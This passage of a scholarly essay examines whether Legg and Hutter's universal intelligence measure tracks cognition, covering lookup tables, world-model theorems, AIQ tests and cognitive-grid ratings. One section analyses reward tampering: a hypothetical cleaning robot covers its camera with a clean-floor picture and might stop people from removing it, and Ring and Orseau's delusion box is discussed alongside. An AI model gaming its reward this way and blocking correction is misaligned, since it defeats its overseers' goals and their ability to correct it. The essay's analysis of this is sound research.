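Legg and Hutter accepted that Block's machine could be used to challenge their measure, as it could any other test based only on external behaviour. They replied that an agent with a very high Υ can, by definition, succeed in a wide range of environments. They "simply do not care" whether it does so with a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of prepared answers.

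Legg and Hutter gave a similar reply to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a system that converses in Chinese although, Searle argued, nothing in it understands the language. If understanding improves an agent's performance in some well-defined situation, Υ already measures it in part, because Υ includes all such situations. If understanding has no measurable effect, they said it was of no practical concern and that they weren't sure how to define it. They treated consciousness, emotion and free will the same way, without denying that these things exist. They thought creativity probably does help an agent adapt.

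This is a good defence of Υ as a measure of what an agent achieves. Someone who wants a machine to find a cure for a disease has no reason to reject one that the machine read from a list. The defence is strongest for the infinite table that copies AIXI exactly, since their actions would be identical in every experiment.

An agent that relies on a finite lookup table repeats its default action forever once the entries run out, whereas a learning agent with the same Υ might continue to adapt. Even someone who cares only about performance therefore has a reason to examine how an agent chooses its actions.

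The defence also doesn't settle what "intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter justified ignoring inner workings by saying they wanted to build powerful and flexible machines. That goal explains why they wanted to measure success, but they also claimed that their equation "captures the concept of machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense", and Block's complaint is about the concept of intelligence.

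Some of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "intelligent." Block used it to mean something like having thought or reason at all, and said explicitly that he did not mean the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Υ places every agent on a scale, with no threshold below which thought is absent. One could consistently hold that a look-up table agent has a very high Υ and doesn't think. For the two measures to diverge, Bringsjord and colleagues need only that the agent has a very high Υ and a low Π.

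### How long a list can the universe hold?

Block's argument required only that his machine be logically possible. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) asked whether the laws of physics would allow such a machine, and calculated how long a conversation it could sustain.

Shieber assumed that speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, based on 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word. A conversation of t seconds then has about 2^(17t) possible versions, and the machine needs storage for all of them. He generously allowed one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres across, throughout a sphere with a radius of roughly 7 billion light years. This gives about 5 × 10^183 bits, enough for a conversation of 37 seconds. In a universe ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, the machine would last less than a second longer, because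 doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds.

A machine of that size could not answer in time, because a signal from its most distant parts would take billions of years to arrive. When Shieber required the answer to arrive within the length of the test, the limit fell to 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit was 5.6 seconds. In his 2015 blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he wrote that a test of a few seconds is "no Turing Test at all".

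A complete list of the possible versions of Block's one-hour conversation would need about 2^60,000 entries, a number with some 18,000 digits. So a machine that converses sensibly for an hour on whatever the examiner chooses isn't reading from a complete list. Shieber concluded in a shorter article that a Turing test can show that a machine meets the extra conditions critics want to add to good behaviour.

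The same arithmetic limits look-up table agents. With ten possible perceptions per cycle and one bit per action, Shieber's universe-sized store would hold a complete table for only 183 cycles. But a table agent doesn't need a complete table to get a high Υ. If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, only one history can occur, so a table for a thousand cycles needs only a thousand entries. A reference machine of the kind Legg and Hutter use has at most about a billion programs of 30 bits or fewer. A table covering all the deterministic environments among them for a thousand cycles each would need at most about a trillion entries, which would fit on a few ordinary hard discs.

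Shieber's limit is severe for a conversation because the examiner has so many choices at every moment. The simplest environments, which individually have the most weight in Υ, may offer very few. If these environments carried nearly all the weight and gave most of their reward early, a physically possible lookup table could have a Υ close to the maximum. Whether they do depends on the reference machine. Physics therefore rules out the tables that would do well in rich environments, but perhaps not every table with a high Υ.

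Legg and Hutter mention a proposal by David Dowe to require that an agent have a compressed representation of its subject. A list of all products of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, whereas a program for long multiplication takes a few lines. An agent with limited storage must find shortcuts like this to do well in environments with many possible histories. But a multiplication program hardly counts as a mind, and the shortcuts an agent finds need not resemble human thought.

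### Does reward call for abilities?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesised that abilities develop from the pursuit of reward itself. In one of their examples, a squirrel trying to get as much food as possible has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and perhaps mislead other squirrels. On this view, perception, planning, memory and social intelligence all serve one goal, so a designer need not specify each separately.

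The squirrel example makes it plausible that abilities help in a rich environment, but it doesn't show that every environment requires them. The squirrel needs them largely because of the forest it lives in. If nuts dropped into its mouth every minute, it would need almost none of them. Υ includes many environments like this, such as the up game, where repeating one action earns all the reward.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number cannot adequately represent several conflicting objectives. They recommended giving the agent a separate reward for each objective, so that it can adapt if priorities change. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues showed that a reward signal can express a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and a condition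 on how they treat delay.

One of the standard axioms excludes absolute priorities. Suppose a rescue robot must never accept even a tiny added risk to a human life, no matter how much property it could save. No finite rewards for lives and property can express this rule, because a large enough chance of saving property would outweigh a small enough risk to a life. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment can base each reward on the whole history, which eases some difficulties about timing, but the rewards still set some exchange rate between lives and property. Υ may therefore fail to measure an agent's skill at following absolute priorities. These criticisms concern which goals Υ covers, so they don't show that an agent could achieve those goals without thinking.

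### The world-model theorem

A more exact argument that success requires cognition comes from *General agents contain world models* (2025), in which Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent must have a certain kind of world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested in 1991 that an agent could behave intelligently without an internal representation, by reacting to what it senses, because the world is its own best model.

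The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes learned simulators and video generators among its examples, and adds that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an approximation of the probabilities that each action will lead from one state of the environment to another.

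They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals to complete in order. The crucial assumption is that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

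The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability p. An outsider who doesn't know p can ask the robot to push the door ten times and let it choose between two goals:

- The door opens at most k times.
- The door opens more than k times.

The robot's first action commits it to either "at most k" or "more than k" openings. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent, so an ideal robot picks "more than k" when k is 2 and "at most k" when k is 3. The outsider can infer from this switch that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. More pushes narrow the range. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole model from the agent's choices alone.

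For an imperfect agent, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of p is at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.3, an agent that achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate at depth 100 gives an error of at most about 0.07. At depth 10,000 the limit falls to 0.007, or to about 0.02 if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate. An agent that can carry out very long plans must therefore hold accurate information about its world, even if it often fails.

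Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, at least in small environments.

By contrast, a second theorem shows that if an agent is optimal only for goals one step ahead, no procedure can recover even rough values of the probabilities from its choices. Such an agent can achieve those goals without a world model.

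Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. Agents may now choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. Without that limit, an agent could toss a coin between the robot's two goals and succeed half the time whatever p was, so we could learn nothing about p from its choices. Cifuentes also found a simpler set of bets for agents that don't choose at random. The agent bets on either a run of successes or a run of failures. If p is 0.35, it prefers two failures in a row to one success, but one success to three failures. These two choices place p between 0.32 and 0.38.

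### Can a look-up table contain a world model?

A look-up table can satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues define an agent as any rule that maps histories and goals to actions, and they say their result holds regardless of the agent's design. They don't discuss look-up tables, but the bets in their proof show what a table would need to satisfy the theorem.

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 trials for each, there are 50 possible values of k, so the outsider has 100,000 questions. The table needs one entry per question for the first action. After that, the agent only has to keep returning to the right state and taking the right action there. It can do so with another 2,000 entries, one for each combination of current state, target state and target action. A spreadsheet could hold the whole table. (Covering every goal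 of that depth, as the theorem's official assumption requires, would take a vastly longer table, but the proof uses only these.)

The table is small because the past doesn't matter in this environment once the agent sees the current state. Shieber's limit applies to agents that need a separate entry for every history.

Such a table contains a world model in the theorem's sense. Somewhere among the 50 entries for each transition, the first action changes from one bet to the other, and the position of that change gives the transition's probability. Whoever or whatever filled in the table had to get this right, but the agent never predicts anything or compares two plans. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or knows anything in a deeper sense.

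Richens and colleagues also suggest that the theorem could explain how a wide range of human cognitive abilities emerge from simple goal-directed behaviour. A world model can support planning, reasoning about uncertainty and, with further assumptions, imagining what would have happened otherwise. But having a model that can support these abilities is different from having the abilities, just as a printed map contains what a traveller needs to plan a route but does no planning itself. They raise a related objection to the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, according to which anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They point out that the supposed model could be a rule that assigns the same action to every state.

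Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't see the current state makes the gap more obvious. In his proof, the best policy chooses its first action carefully and then moves at random forever, so only the first action reflects what the agent knows. This works because random movement eventually reaches every state and the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent could achieve such a goal without realising it, because the goals refer to states it may never observe. If the goals referred only to observations, the agent would not need to know the underlying world. He also suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

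It is also hard to infer the competence that the theorem assumes from a high Υ. The theorem's tasks do have counterparts in Υ, since an environment can show the agent a goal as its first observation and give a reward of 1 when the agent achieves it. But an agent can fail in a complex environment of this kind and lose almost none of its Υ. The theorem also assumes an agent that already acts well in one particular world. An agent measured by Υ starts without knowing which world it is in, so even AIXI would not meet the assumption when first placed in an unfamiliar maze.

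An agent that succeeds at long, varied tasks must therefore contain knowledge, in the weak sense of information that someone could extract. A lookup table and a planner can contain the same knowledge, but only the planner has an ability to plan that MCG+ would count.

### When the agent controls its own reward

An agent that gains control of its reward signal may need even less cognitive ability to earn reward. Legg and Hutter conceded that their framework would be meaningless if an agent had complete control of its reward, which they compared to taking drugs. They made reward part of the environment for that reason.

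That removes the problem from the definition, but some environments still have it. A cleaning robot might receive its reward from a camera that checks whether the floor looks clean. If the robot can tape a picture of a clean floor over the lens, it collects full reward in a filthy room. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter what it observes, and argued that a reward-seeking agent would use it to get the maximum reward.

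Once the picture is in place, the robot's best policy may be to do nothing, much like the constant agent. But getting to that point could take considerable ability, because the robot has to find out where its reward comes from, reach the camera and perhaps stop people from removing the picture. How much cognition this takes depends on how well the designer protected the camera. If it is badly protected, high reward is poor evidence of any ability.

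The robot gets the maximum score in this environment because Υ counts only the reward, not whether the floor is clean. Someone who cares about clean floors would disagree with the score without considering whether the robot thinks. This is a problem for the claim that Υ measures success at goals, the part of Legg and Hutter's position that Block's argument did not refute.

### Behaviour as evidence

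Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks defended judging intelligence by behaviour in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at length. They argued that some current AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They wrote that we judge other people by conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand, and that no single test decides the matter. They thought it unfair to demand more of machines.

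They didn't count every impressive performance as general intelligence. In their view, a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. They also rejected the objection that language models have no world model, arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. A long enough list of answers to "what if" questions would meet this undemanding standard.

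The philosopher Tim Maudlin made much the same objection as Block in the comments at Daily Nous. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could handle any task with typed questions and answers, but nobody would call it intelligent. He added that we judge other people by their behaviour and also by our knowledge that they have human brains and, usually, that nobody is feeding them answers by phone. He therefore considered good behaviour from a machine weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a person, and saw no bias in treating it that way.

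Maudlin is right that background knowledge affects what we should infer. If a student gets full marks, it matters whether she saw the answers beforehand. But Shieber's calculation shows that the complete table is an unlikely explanation when a machine handles a long, open conversation. Maudlin replied to another commenter that the table's size was irrelevant, because language models had shown that an unintelligent system with good outputs need not be larger than the universe. He assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

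Behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence without being what intelligence consists of, just as a fever is evidence of an infection. Block accepted that we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do. The argument in *Nature* is compatible with Block's argument as far as it concerns evidence. It offers less support for Υ as a definition, because Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success, which rules out a system that succeeds without being intelligent.

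Maudlin's own standard is closer to MCG+. He thinks we should attribute intelligence to something when we have good reason to believe that it produces its behaviour in ways "appropriately similar" to ours. He would attribute it more readily to a silicon-based alien than to a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Block's Martians are a difficulty for this standard. They hold conversations and write for our journals, and if Martian psychologists then report that Martian minds work very differently from ours, it is hard to see why we should stop considering them intelligent.

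## What happens when tests of both kinds are run on real agents?

No published study appears to have scored the same agent on both an approximation of Υ and MCG+. Researchers have run each kind of test separately, so the results are only indirect evidence about the 2024 claim. A test based on Υ ranked several learning programs in the order its designers expected, but in a related test people did no better than a simple learning program. Cognitive assessment gave language models low ratings even when they performed well, mainly because they don't work the way psychological theories say people do.

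### Estimating Υ with random programs

In 2011 Legg and Veness turned Υ into a practical test, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). A computer draws a program at random, runs it as an environment and records the agent's total reward. It repeats this for N programs, and the agent's AIQ is the average:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V(π, pᵢ), over the sampled programs p₁ to p_N

The formula needs no weights because each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so shorter programs are already more likely to be drawn. The method also avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity, which can take a lot of computation. To find the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-Test, the test of letter sequences, a computer had to run more than two trillion programs. However, the examiner knows only the length of one program for each environment, and a shorter program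 for the same environment may exist.

Legg and Veness chose BF as their reference machine. BF is a programming language with eight instructions that mostly move along a tape of cells and change the numbers in them. They added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's past actions, and it writes an observation and a reward, which is rescaled to lie between −100 and 100.

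AIQ differs from Υ in several ways. It leaves out any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond in some cycle, though about 90 per cent of programs stayed within the limit. Because nobody can tell in advance whether a program's rewards will add up to more than 1, Legg and Veness used fixed-length runs and added up the rewards without discounting. They also ran each program a second time with the sign of its rewards reversed, so any agent that ignores its rewards averages zero.

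They compared six agents, listed here from the lowest score to the highest:

| Agent | How it chooses its actions |
| --- | --- |
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how much future reward to expect from each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
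| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns to predict the environment and plans by simulating possible futures |

The three agents with a Q in their names use versions of Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI. Each agent was tested on 10,000 programs, except MC-AIXI, which needs much more computation.

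This was the order when each run lasted 100,000 cycles. In shorter runs all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its place at the top because it learns slowly. Legg and Veness tried without success to modify it to do as well in short runs. Which agent is more intelligent by this test therefore depends partly on the length of the runs.

Legg and Veness's results changed little when they altered details of the BF reference machine, such as the number of symbols on the tape or the order in which a program writes the reward and the observation. They took some hope from the fact that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried. But the alterations were small changes to one machine, so they provide little evidence about what would happen with a very different one.

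Legg and Veness concluded that the test gave sensible results, because the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. They acknowledged that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they tried different settings for each agent on the test itself and reported the best results. And all the agents except Random were designed to earn reward, so it isn't surprising that the more sophisticated ones earned more. A chess computer or a person would have been a harder case, because people disagree about where they should rank on Υ.

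The experiment provides some evidence about cognitive abilities. When Legg and Veness let MC-AIXI simulate more futures before each action, its score rose consistently. Letting it learn from longer stretches of history seemed to help only up to a point, though the margin of error was too large to be sure. Planning therefore increased the agent's reward in these environments, though a look-up table could in principle have earned the same reward without planning.

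Legg and Veness also measured the length of the sampled programs. Almost 40 per cent had 10 symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. A symbol in this version of BF is worth a little over three bits, so 30 symbols come to about 100 bits, the threshold in Alexander's objection that simple environments almost completely determine Υ. On this machine, at least, the environments below that threshold are not all trivial. Legg and Veness found environments with fewer than 5 symbols uninteresting, but by 30 symbols many seemed "quite incomprehensible" to them.

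### People and a learning program take the same test

In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe an attempt to build a test that people, animals and machines could all take. The Λ in the test's name refers to a class of environments and is unrelated to Lambda, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's measure of cognitive consciousness, which is also written Λ.

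Each environment in Λone consists of connected cells. Each action moves the player to another cell or leaves it in place. Two other figures, called Good and Evil, move around following the same kind of pattern. Good leaves a positive reward in its cell and Evil a negative one, and the player collects whatever reward is in the cell it occupies. To do well, the player has to work out which figure is Good, learn its pattern and keep meeting that figure. The score is the average reward, and a player that moves at random has an expected score of zero.

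The test has seven environments, with three to nine cells each. The player gets 20 moves in the smallest and 80 in the largest. All 350 moves would take a person about 23 minutes at four seconds a move. People see the cells on a screen, with symbols chosen to have no obvious meaning, because a skull for Evil, for example, would have revealed the answer. A program receives the same information as data.

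In an experiment published in 2011, a Q-learning program took a test of this kind by itself. It scored better than a random player, and its rewards varied with the difficulty of the environments as the theory predicted. In a second experiment the same year, people and Q-learning faced the same environments. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues write that the results did not show the expected difference in intelligence, and Legg and Veness write that people did no better than the program.

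Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- The environments were simple enough for Q-learning to keep track of the possible situations with some success. With three cells, for instance, there are only 18 ways to place the player, Good and Evil, because Good and Evil can't share a cell. With nine cells there are 648.
- People could not use what they had learned in one environment in the next, although this is something they should be better at than a simple program.
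- Good and Evil did not react to the player, so social skills were useless.
- The environments contained no noise.

Legg and Veness had a similar explanation. They suspected that the patterns had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was a step in the right direction but missed some components of intelligence, so it could not yet place different kinds of individuals on one scale. They concluded this because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Almost everyone shares this belief, but it doesn't come from a measure of reward. Someone who defined intelligence as success at earning reward could have kept the test and changed their opinion of people. Legg and Hutter had suspected that people's Υ might not be much higher than that of some learning algorithms.

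The experiment can't confirm that suspicion, because Λone approximates Υ only loosely. Λone uses seven environments of one type, and Legg and Veness objected that such environments don't come from a reference machine that can run any program. Υ also includes longer environments where early lessons help later, and a person might do much better in those.

### Rating Watson, AlphaGo and programs for analogy

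Lieto's first assessments with the Minimal Cognitive Grid were qualitative. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, he found no cognition at all in Watson or AlphaGo, despite announcements of an age of "cognitive computing". Da Pelo and colleagues, who include Lieto, state the verdict more narrowly, denying only that these systems work as human minds do.

AlphaGo plays only one complicated game, so its Υ is presumably very low, like Deep Blue's. It is therefore not an example of a high Υ with a low rating on the grid.

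Donvito and Lieto later compared the Structure-Mapping Engine and CogSketch with large language models and MET^CL, a program that builds metaphors by combining typical properties of two concepts. MET^CL is based on the theory that people understand "My lawyer is a shark" by placing the lawyer in an improvised category of vicious beings. Their scores, the first set in the table below, run from 0 to 1, and structure counts for half the total.

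| System | Structure | Generality | Performance match | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CogSketch | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Structure-Mapping Engine | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| MET^CL | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Language models (average) | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Language models come last although they cover far more abilities than the others. Their structure score is so low that even full marks for generality and performance match would raise their total only to about 0.55, still below CogSketch's.

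Even that structure score may be too high. Donvito and Lieto credit language models with one of the six mechanisms, the ability to draw new conclusions about one subject from an analogy with another. They write that the models behave equivalently but don't implement this mechanism as the theory defines it. Under the grid's own distinction, equivalent behaviour makes a component functional rather than structural. Without this credit, the overall score would fall to about 0.27.

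The performance scores are harder to trust, for reasons that mostly work against language models. The language model Llama got 88 per cent on Raven's Progressive Matrices, and Donvito and Lieto note that its results declined as the problems became more complex, as people's do. Yet they enter its errors as unlike those of people. If they had entered them as humanlike, Llama's performance match on this test would have been 0.94 instead of 0.44, slightly above CogSketch's 0.92. (There is some reason for treating the two systems differently. CogSketch failed on particular problems that people also find hard, which is stronger evidence than a general decline.)

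Missing data also distort the scores, so a model far less accurate than people can count as a better match for them than one that is nearly as accurate. When nobody has studied a model's errors, Donvito and Lieto use its accuracy score alone. On one test of choosing analogous stories, the model Flan-T5 got 45 per cent against 86 per cent for people, and its performance match was 0.71. On another, a GPT-4 model got 89 per cent against 96 per cent for people, but its performance match was only 0.47 because Donvito and Lieto judged its errors to be unlike people's.

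The two types of system also took different tests. The Structure-Mapping Engine and CogSketch have a performance score from only one test, Raven's, and Donvito and Lieto accept that their average would probably fall if they took more tests. MET^CL has no human baseline. Seventy judges rated its metaphors 6 out of 10 on average, and Donvito and Lieto compared this with a perfect 10, which human writers might not have reached either.

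Stronger evidence against humanlike reasoning in language models comes from an experiment in which 136 people and three GPT models continued letter patterns in unfamiliar alphabets, some with the letters rearranged and some made of other symbols. People got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-3.5 35 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent. When people were wrong, they most often applied another plausible rule, while more of the GPT models' mistakes involved misapplied rules or no recognisable rule. The results suggest that the models relied partly on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. Donvito and Lieto say nobody has yet assessed newer systems systematically on tasks like these, so the ranking describes models up to GPT-4o.

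Correcting Llama's error score would raise the language models' overall average by only about 0.01, which would not change the order of the systems. Giving structure, generality and performance match equal weight doesn't change the order either. Language models pass MET^CL only if these three have equal weight and senses and movement also count for less in the generality score.

### Centaur and the two-step task

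Da Pelo and colleagues used the same scoring method in LAPITHS, their framework for judging whether a model that behaves like people also thinks like them. They tested Centaur, the language model trained on human decisions, on a game called the two-step task. The player chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. The player then chooses one of two aliens on that planet, each with a chance of giving treasure that drifts slowly during the game.

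Sometimes a rocket takes a player to the planet it rarely goes to, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats successful choices will take the same rocket again, while one who thinks about where the rockets usually go will switch to the other, because it is more likely to reach that planet. People use a mixture of these strategies.

Da Pelo and colleagues derived four structural requirements from theories of how people play. A model should learn a little from each result as it plays, evaluate rockets by combining the flight probabilities with the value of each planet, remember what happened between its choice and the result, and have a memory as limited as a person's. They judged that Centaur met only the third requirement. It scored 0.17 for structure, 0.37 for generality, 0.96 for performance match and 0.42 overall.

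The fourth requirement shows how far this score is from measuring power. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, but Centaur can draw on the whole record of the game, so it loses marks for remembering more. The formula treats any difference from the baseline as a fault, so Centaur also loses a few marks on accuracy for predicting people's choices better than the specialised psychological model used as the baseline.

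Da Pelo and colleagues then tested whether a model needs Centaur's training to predict human choices closely. They gave five ordinary language models a document about the game to consult, and measured how well each model predicted people's choices. Centaur did as well as a model that always gives the person's actual choice a probability of 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. On the same measure, the five other models scored 56 to 58 per cent, a psychological model scored 54 per cent, and Llama 3.1, the model from which Centaur was made, scored 53 per cent.

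The best of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, was not significantly worse than Centaur, but the other four were. The statistical comparison is also approximate, because Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate the five models' probabilities by asking each model for each decision 150 times, whereas they took Centaur's directly from the model.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the document included the rewards available in the current trial, which a human player doesn't know when choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, Llama 4 Maverick fell to the equivalent of 51 per cent and GPT-5.1 to 50 per cent, about the same as guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that untrained models can predict people as well as Centaur on equal terms. It does support their broader argument that a good fit is weak evidence of a humanlike mechanism, since models given the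 rewards came close to Centaur's fit.

The comparison with brain scans has a similar weakness. Centaur's developers used its internal states to predict brain activity in people playing the game, with a peak correlation of about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues asked three language models to state the activity in 14 brain regions for each decision, and obtained average correlations between 0.86 and 0.93. But their instructions included an example pattern of activity, and they acknowledge that the models may have partly reproduced its general shape. They also acknowledge that the two sets of correlations are not directly comparable. The result is a good reason to distrust high correlations obtained in this way, but it doesn't show what Centaur's lower correlation means.

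### Ability profiles and the claim about perception

The generality scores in both studies come from short profiles of abilities. Donvito and Lieto based the profile categories on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a detailed classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from test results. A system gets 1 for a category it covers, 0.5 for one it partly covers and 0 otherwise. Da Pelo and colleagues used the same categories for Centaur.

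| System | Quantitative knowledge | Fluid reasoning | Visual processing | Language | Senses and movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure-Mapping Engine | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CogSketch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| MET^CL | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Centaur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Language models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A system can get full marks in an area and still perform worse than people do. Donvito and Lieto give language models full marks for fluid reasoning, which includes solving unfamiliar problems, although they cite a study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 solved fewer than 4 of 40 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The median person solved 15. Later models have done far better on these puzzles, so the generous mark is now easier to defend.

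The column for visual processing is relevant to a second claim that Bringsjord and colleagues made in 2024. They wrote that the most praised AI agents were "devoid of human-level perceptual intelligence", and that OpenAI's GPT models could not answer questions about a picture of assorted objects, though many young children could. The questions included whether there were fewer than seven birds, and whether something people use to improve their vision was below at least two other objects. They did not report which GPT models they tested, how often they tested them, or how the models scored.

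The claim was true of GPT models that accept only text, because they can't receive pictures. It is much less convincing for models that accept images. Donvito and Lieto report that GPT-4V, an earlier model of this kind, was good at identifying objects and answering direct questions about where they were, which is most of what these questions require. They also report that such models do much worse with complex scenes and abstract visual problems. By 2026, Lieto himself had used his grid to give language models full marks for covering visual processing.

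This is evidence that current models have some visual perception, but it doesn't establish that they perceive at a human level. The mark depends on which tasks the models can do, and the evidence for it comes from models much older than those of 2026. Bringsjord and colleagues also wanted an agent not just to name objects but to direct its attention to things around it and use what it perceives in reasoning and decisions. A model that answers questions about a photograph shows some of this ability, but it doesn't have to look around a room or notice something unexpected.

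The memory part of the test is also hard to transfer to language models. A person has to answer without the picture, but a language model usually still has it in its input. To make the conditions equal, the examiner would have to remove the picture and decide what the model may keep.

### Evidence about both measures together

The closest thing to a joint test was done with people, who took both the C-Test and a conventional IQ test. The C-Test is derived from the theory of computation and is based on the same idea of complexity as Υ, but it gives the test-taker no environment to explore. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues report that people's scores on the two tests correlated highly.

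That correlation may not hold for machines. The people who took both tests had the same basic kind of mind, so a difference in general ability could affect both scores, but the 2024 claim is about agents built in very different ways. In 2003, P. Sanghi and David Dowe showed that specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who include Dowe, took this as confirmation that the C-Test was not suitable for every kind of subject.

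In the experiment with people and Q-learning, the two earned similar rewards, even though people have all the faculties that MCG+ assesses and Q-learning has little more than a table of expected rewards and a rule for updating it. This is the best experimental evidence that a reward-based test can miss large differences in cognitive make-up. It doesn't establish the 2024 claim, because matching people on a 350-move test doesn't mean that Q-learning has close to the highest possible Υ. Also, nobody calculated Π for people or for Q-learning.

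A direct comparison would be possible, at least on a small scale. Legg and Veness published the code for AIQ, and a language model could in principle take the test, since the observations and rewards are only symbols. The full version would require 10,000 programs with 100,000 cycles each, or a billion decisions, so the experimenter would need fewer programs and shorter runs. MCG+ can't be used for the other score until Bringsjord and colleagues publish the function that produces Π, but Donvito and Lieto's version of the grid could replace it. The experimenter would still have to choose a psychological theory for an agent that plays thousands of unrelated games. The structure scores for analogy and for the two-step task come from different theories, so it isn't clear how to combine them into a rating of the whole agent.

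## Should the formal science of intelligence be revised?

Researchers' proposals range from leaving Υ unchanged to no longer measuring intelligence with a single number. Two agents are useful for testing each proposal. The look-up table agent can get arbitrarily close to the highest Υ, and the constant-action agent can do the same on a reference machine that favours its action. If a revised measure still ranks both near the top, it hasn't removed the divergence claimed in 2024.

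### Keep the definition and improve the tests

Legg and Hutter would keep Υ and look for better tests. They wanted a definition that covers people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, doesn't depend on particular senses, goals or hardware, and rests on principles unlikely to change. People once regarded memory and calculation as hallmarks of intelligence, but machines now do both easily, and brute-force search turned out to handle most of chess. Anyone who defines intelligence by a list of such abilities may have to revise the definition whenever a machine masters one of them.

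A fixed definition also gives test designers a standard to check their tests against. Psychologists can check an IQ test for children by seeing whether it predicts success at school. Legg and Hutter note that it isn't clear how to check a test for animals this way. If success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. The same problem arises for machines, and Υ is a standard that doesn't depend on the examiner's opinion of which machine is cleverer.

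The standard is hard to apply because nobody can calculate Υ. Legg and Veness therefore had to judge their results by which agents they already considered more intelligent, and the Λone test had to be judged the same way. Legg and Hutter had hoped for an objective definition that an examiner could turn into an effective test. Υ falls short of objectivity as long as the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine.

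*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, presents an open-ended test for AI models that becomes more complex as it goes on. They base it on the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference, and avoid questions and expected answers that centre on people. Because it tests compression and prediction, it is closer to Solomonoff's theory than to Υ, which also depends on how well an agent chooses its actions.

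Keeping Υ doesn't change either agent's score. Legg and Hutter don't mind how the look-up table agent succeeds. The constant-action agent is more awkward for them, because it succeeds only under a particular choice of reference machine, and they have no agreed reason to reject that machine.

### Choose better environments

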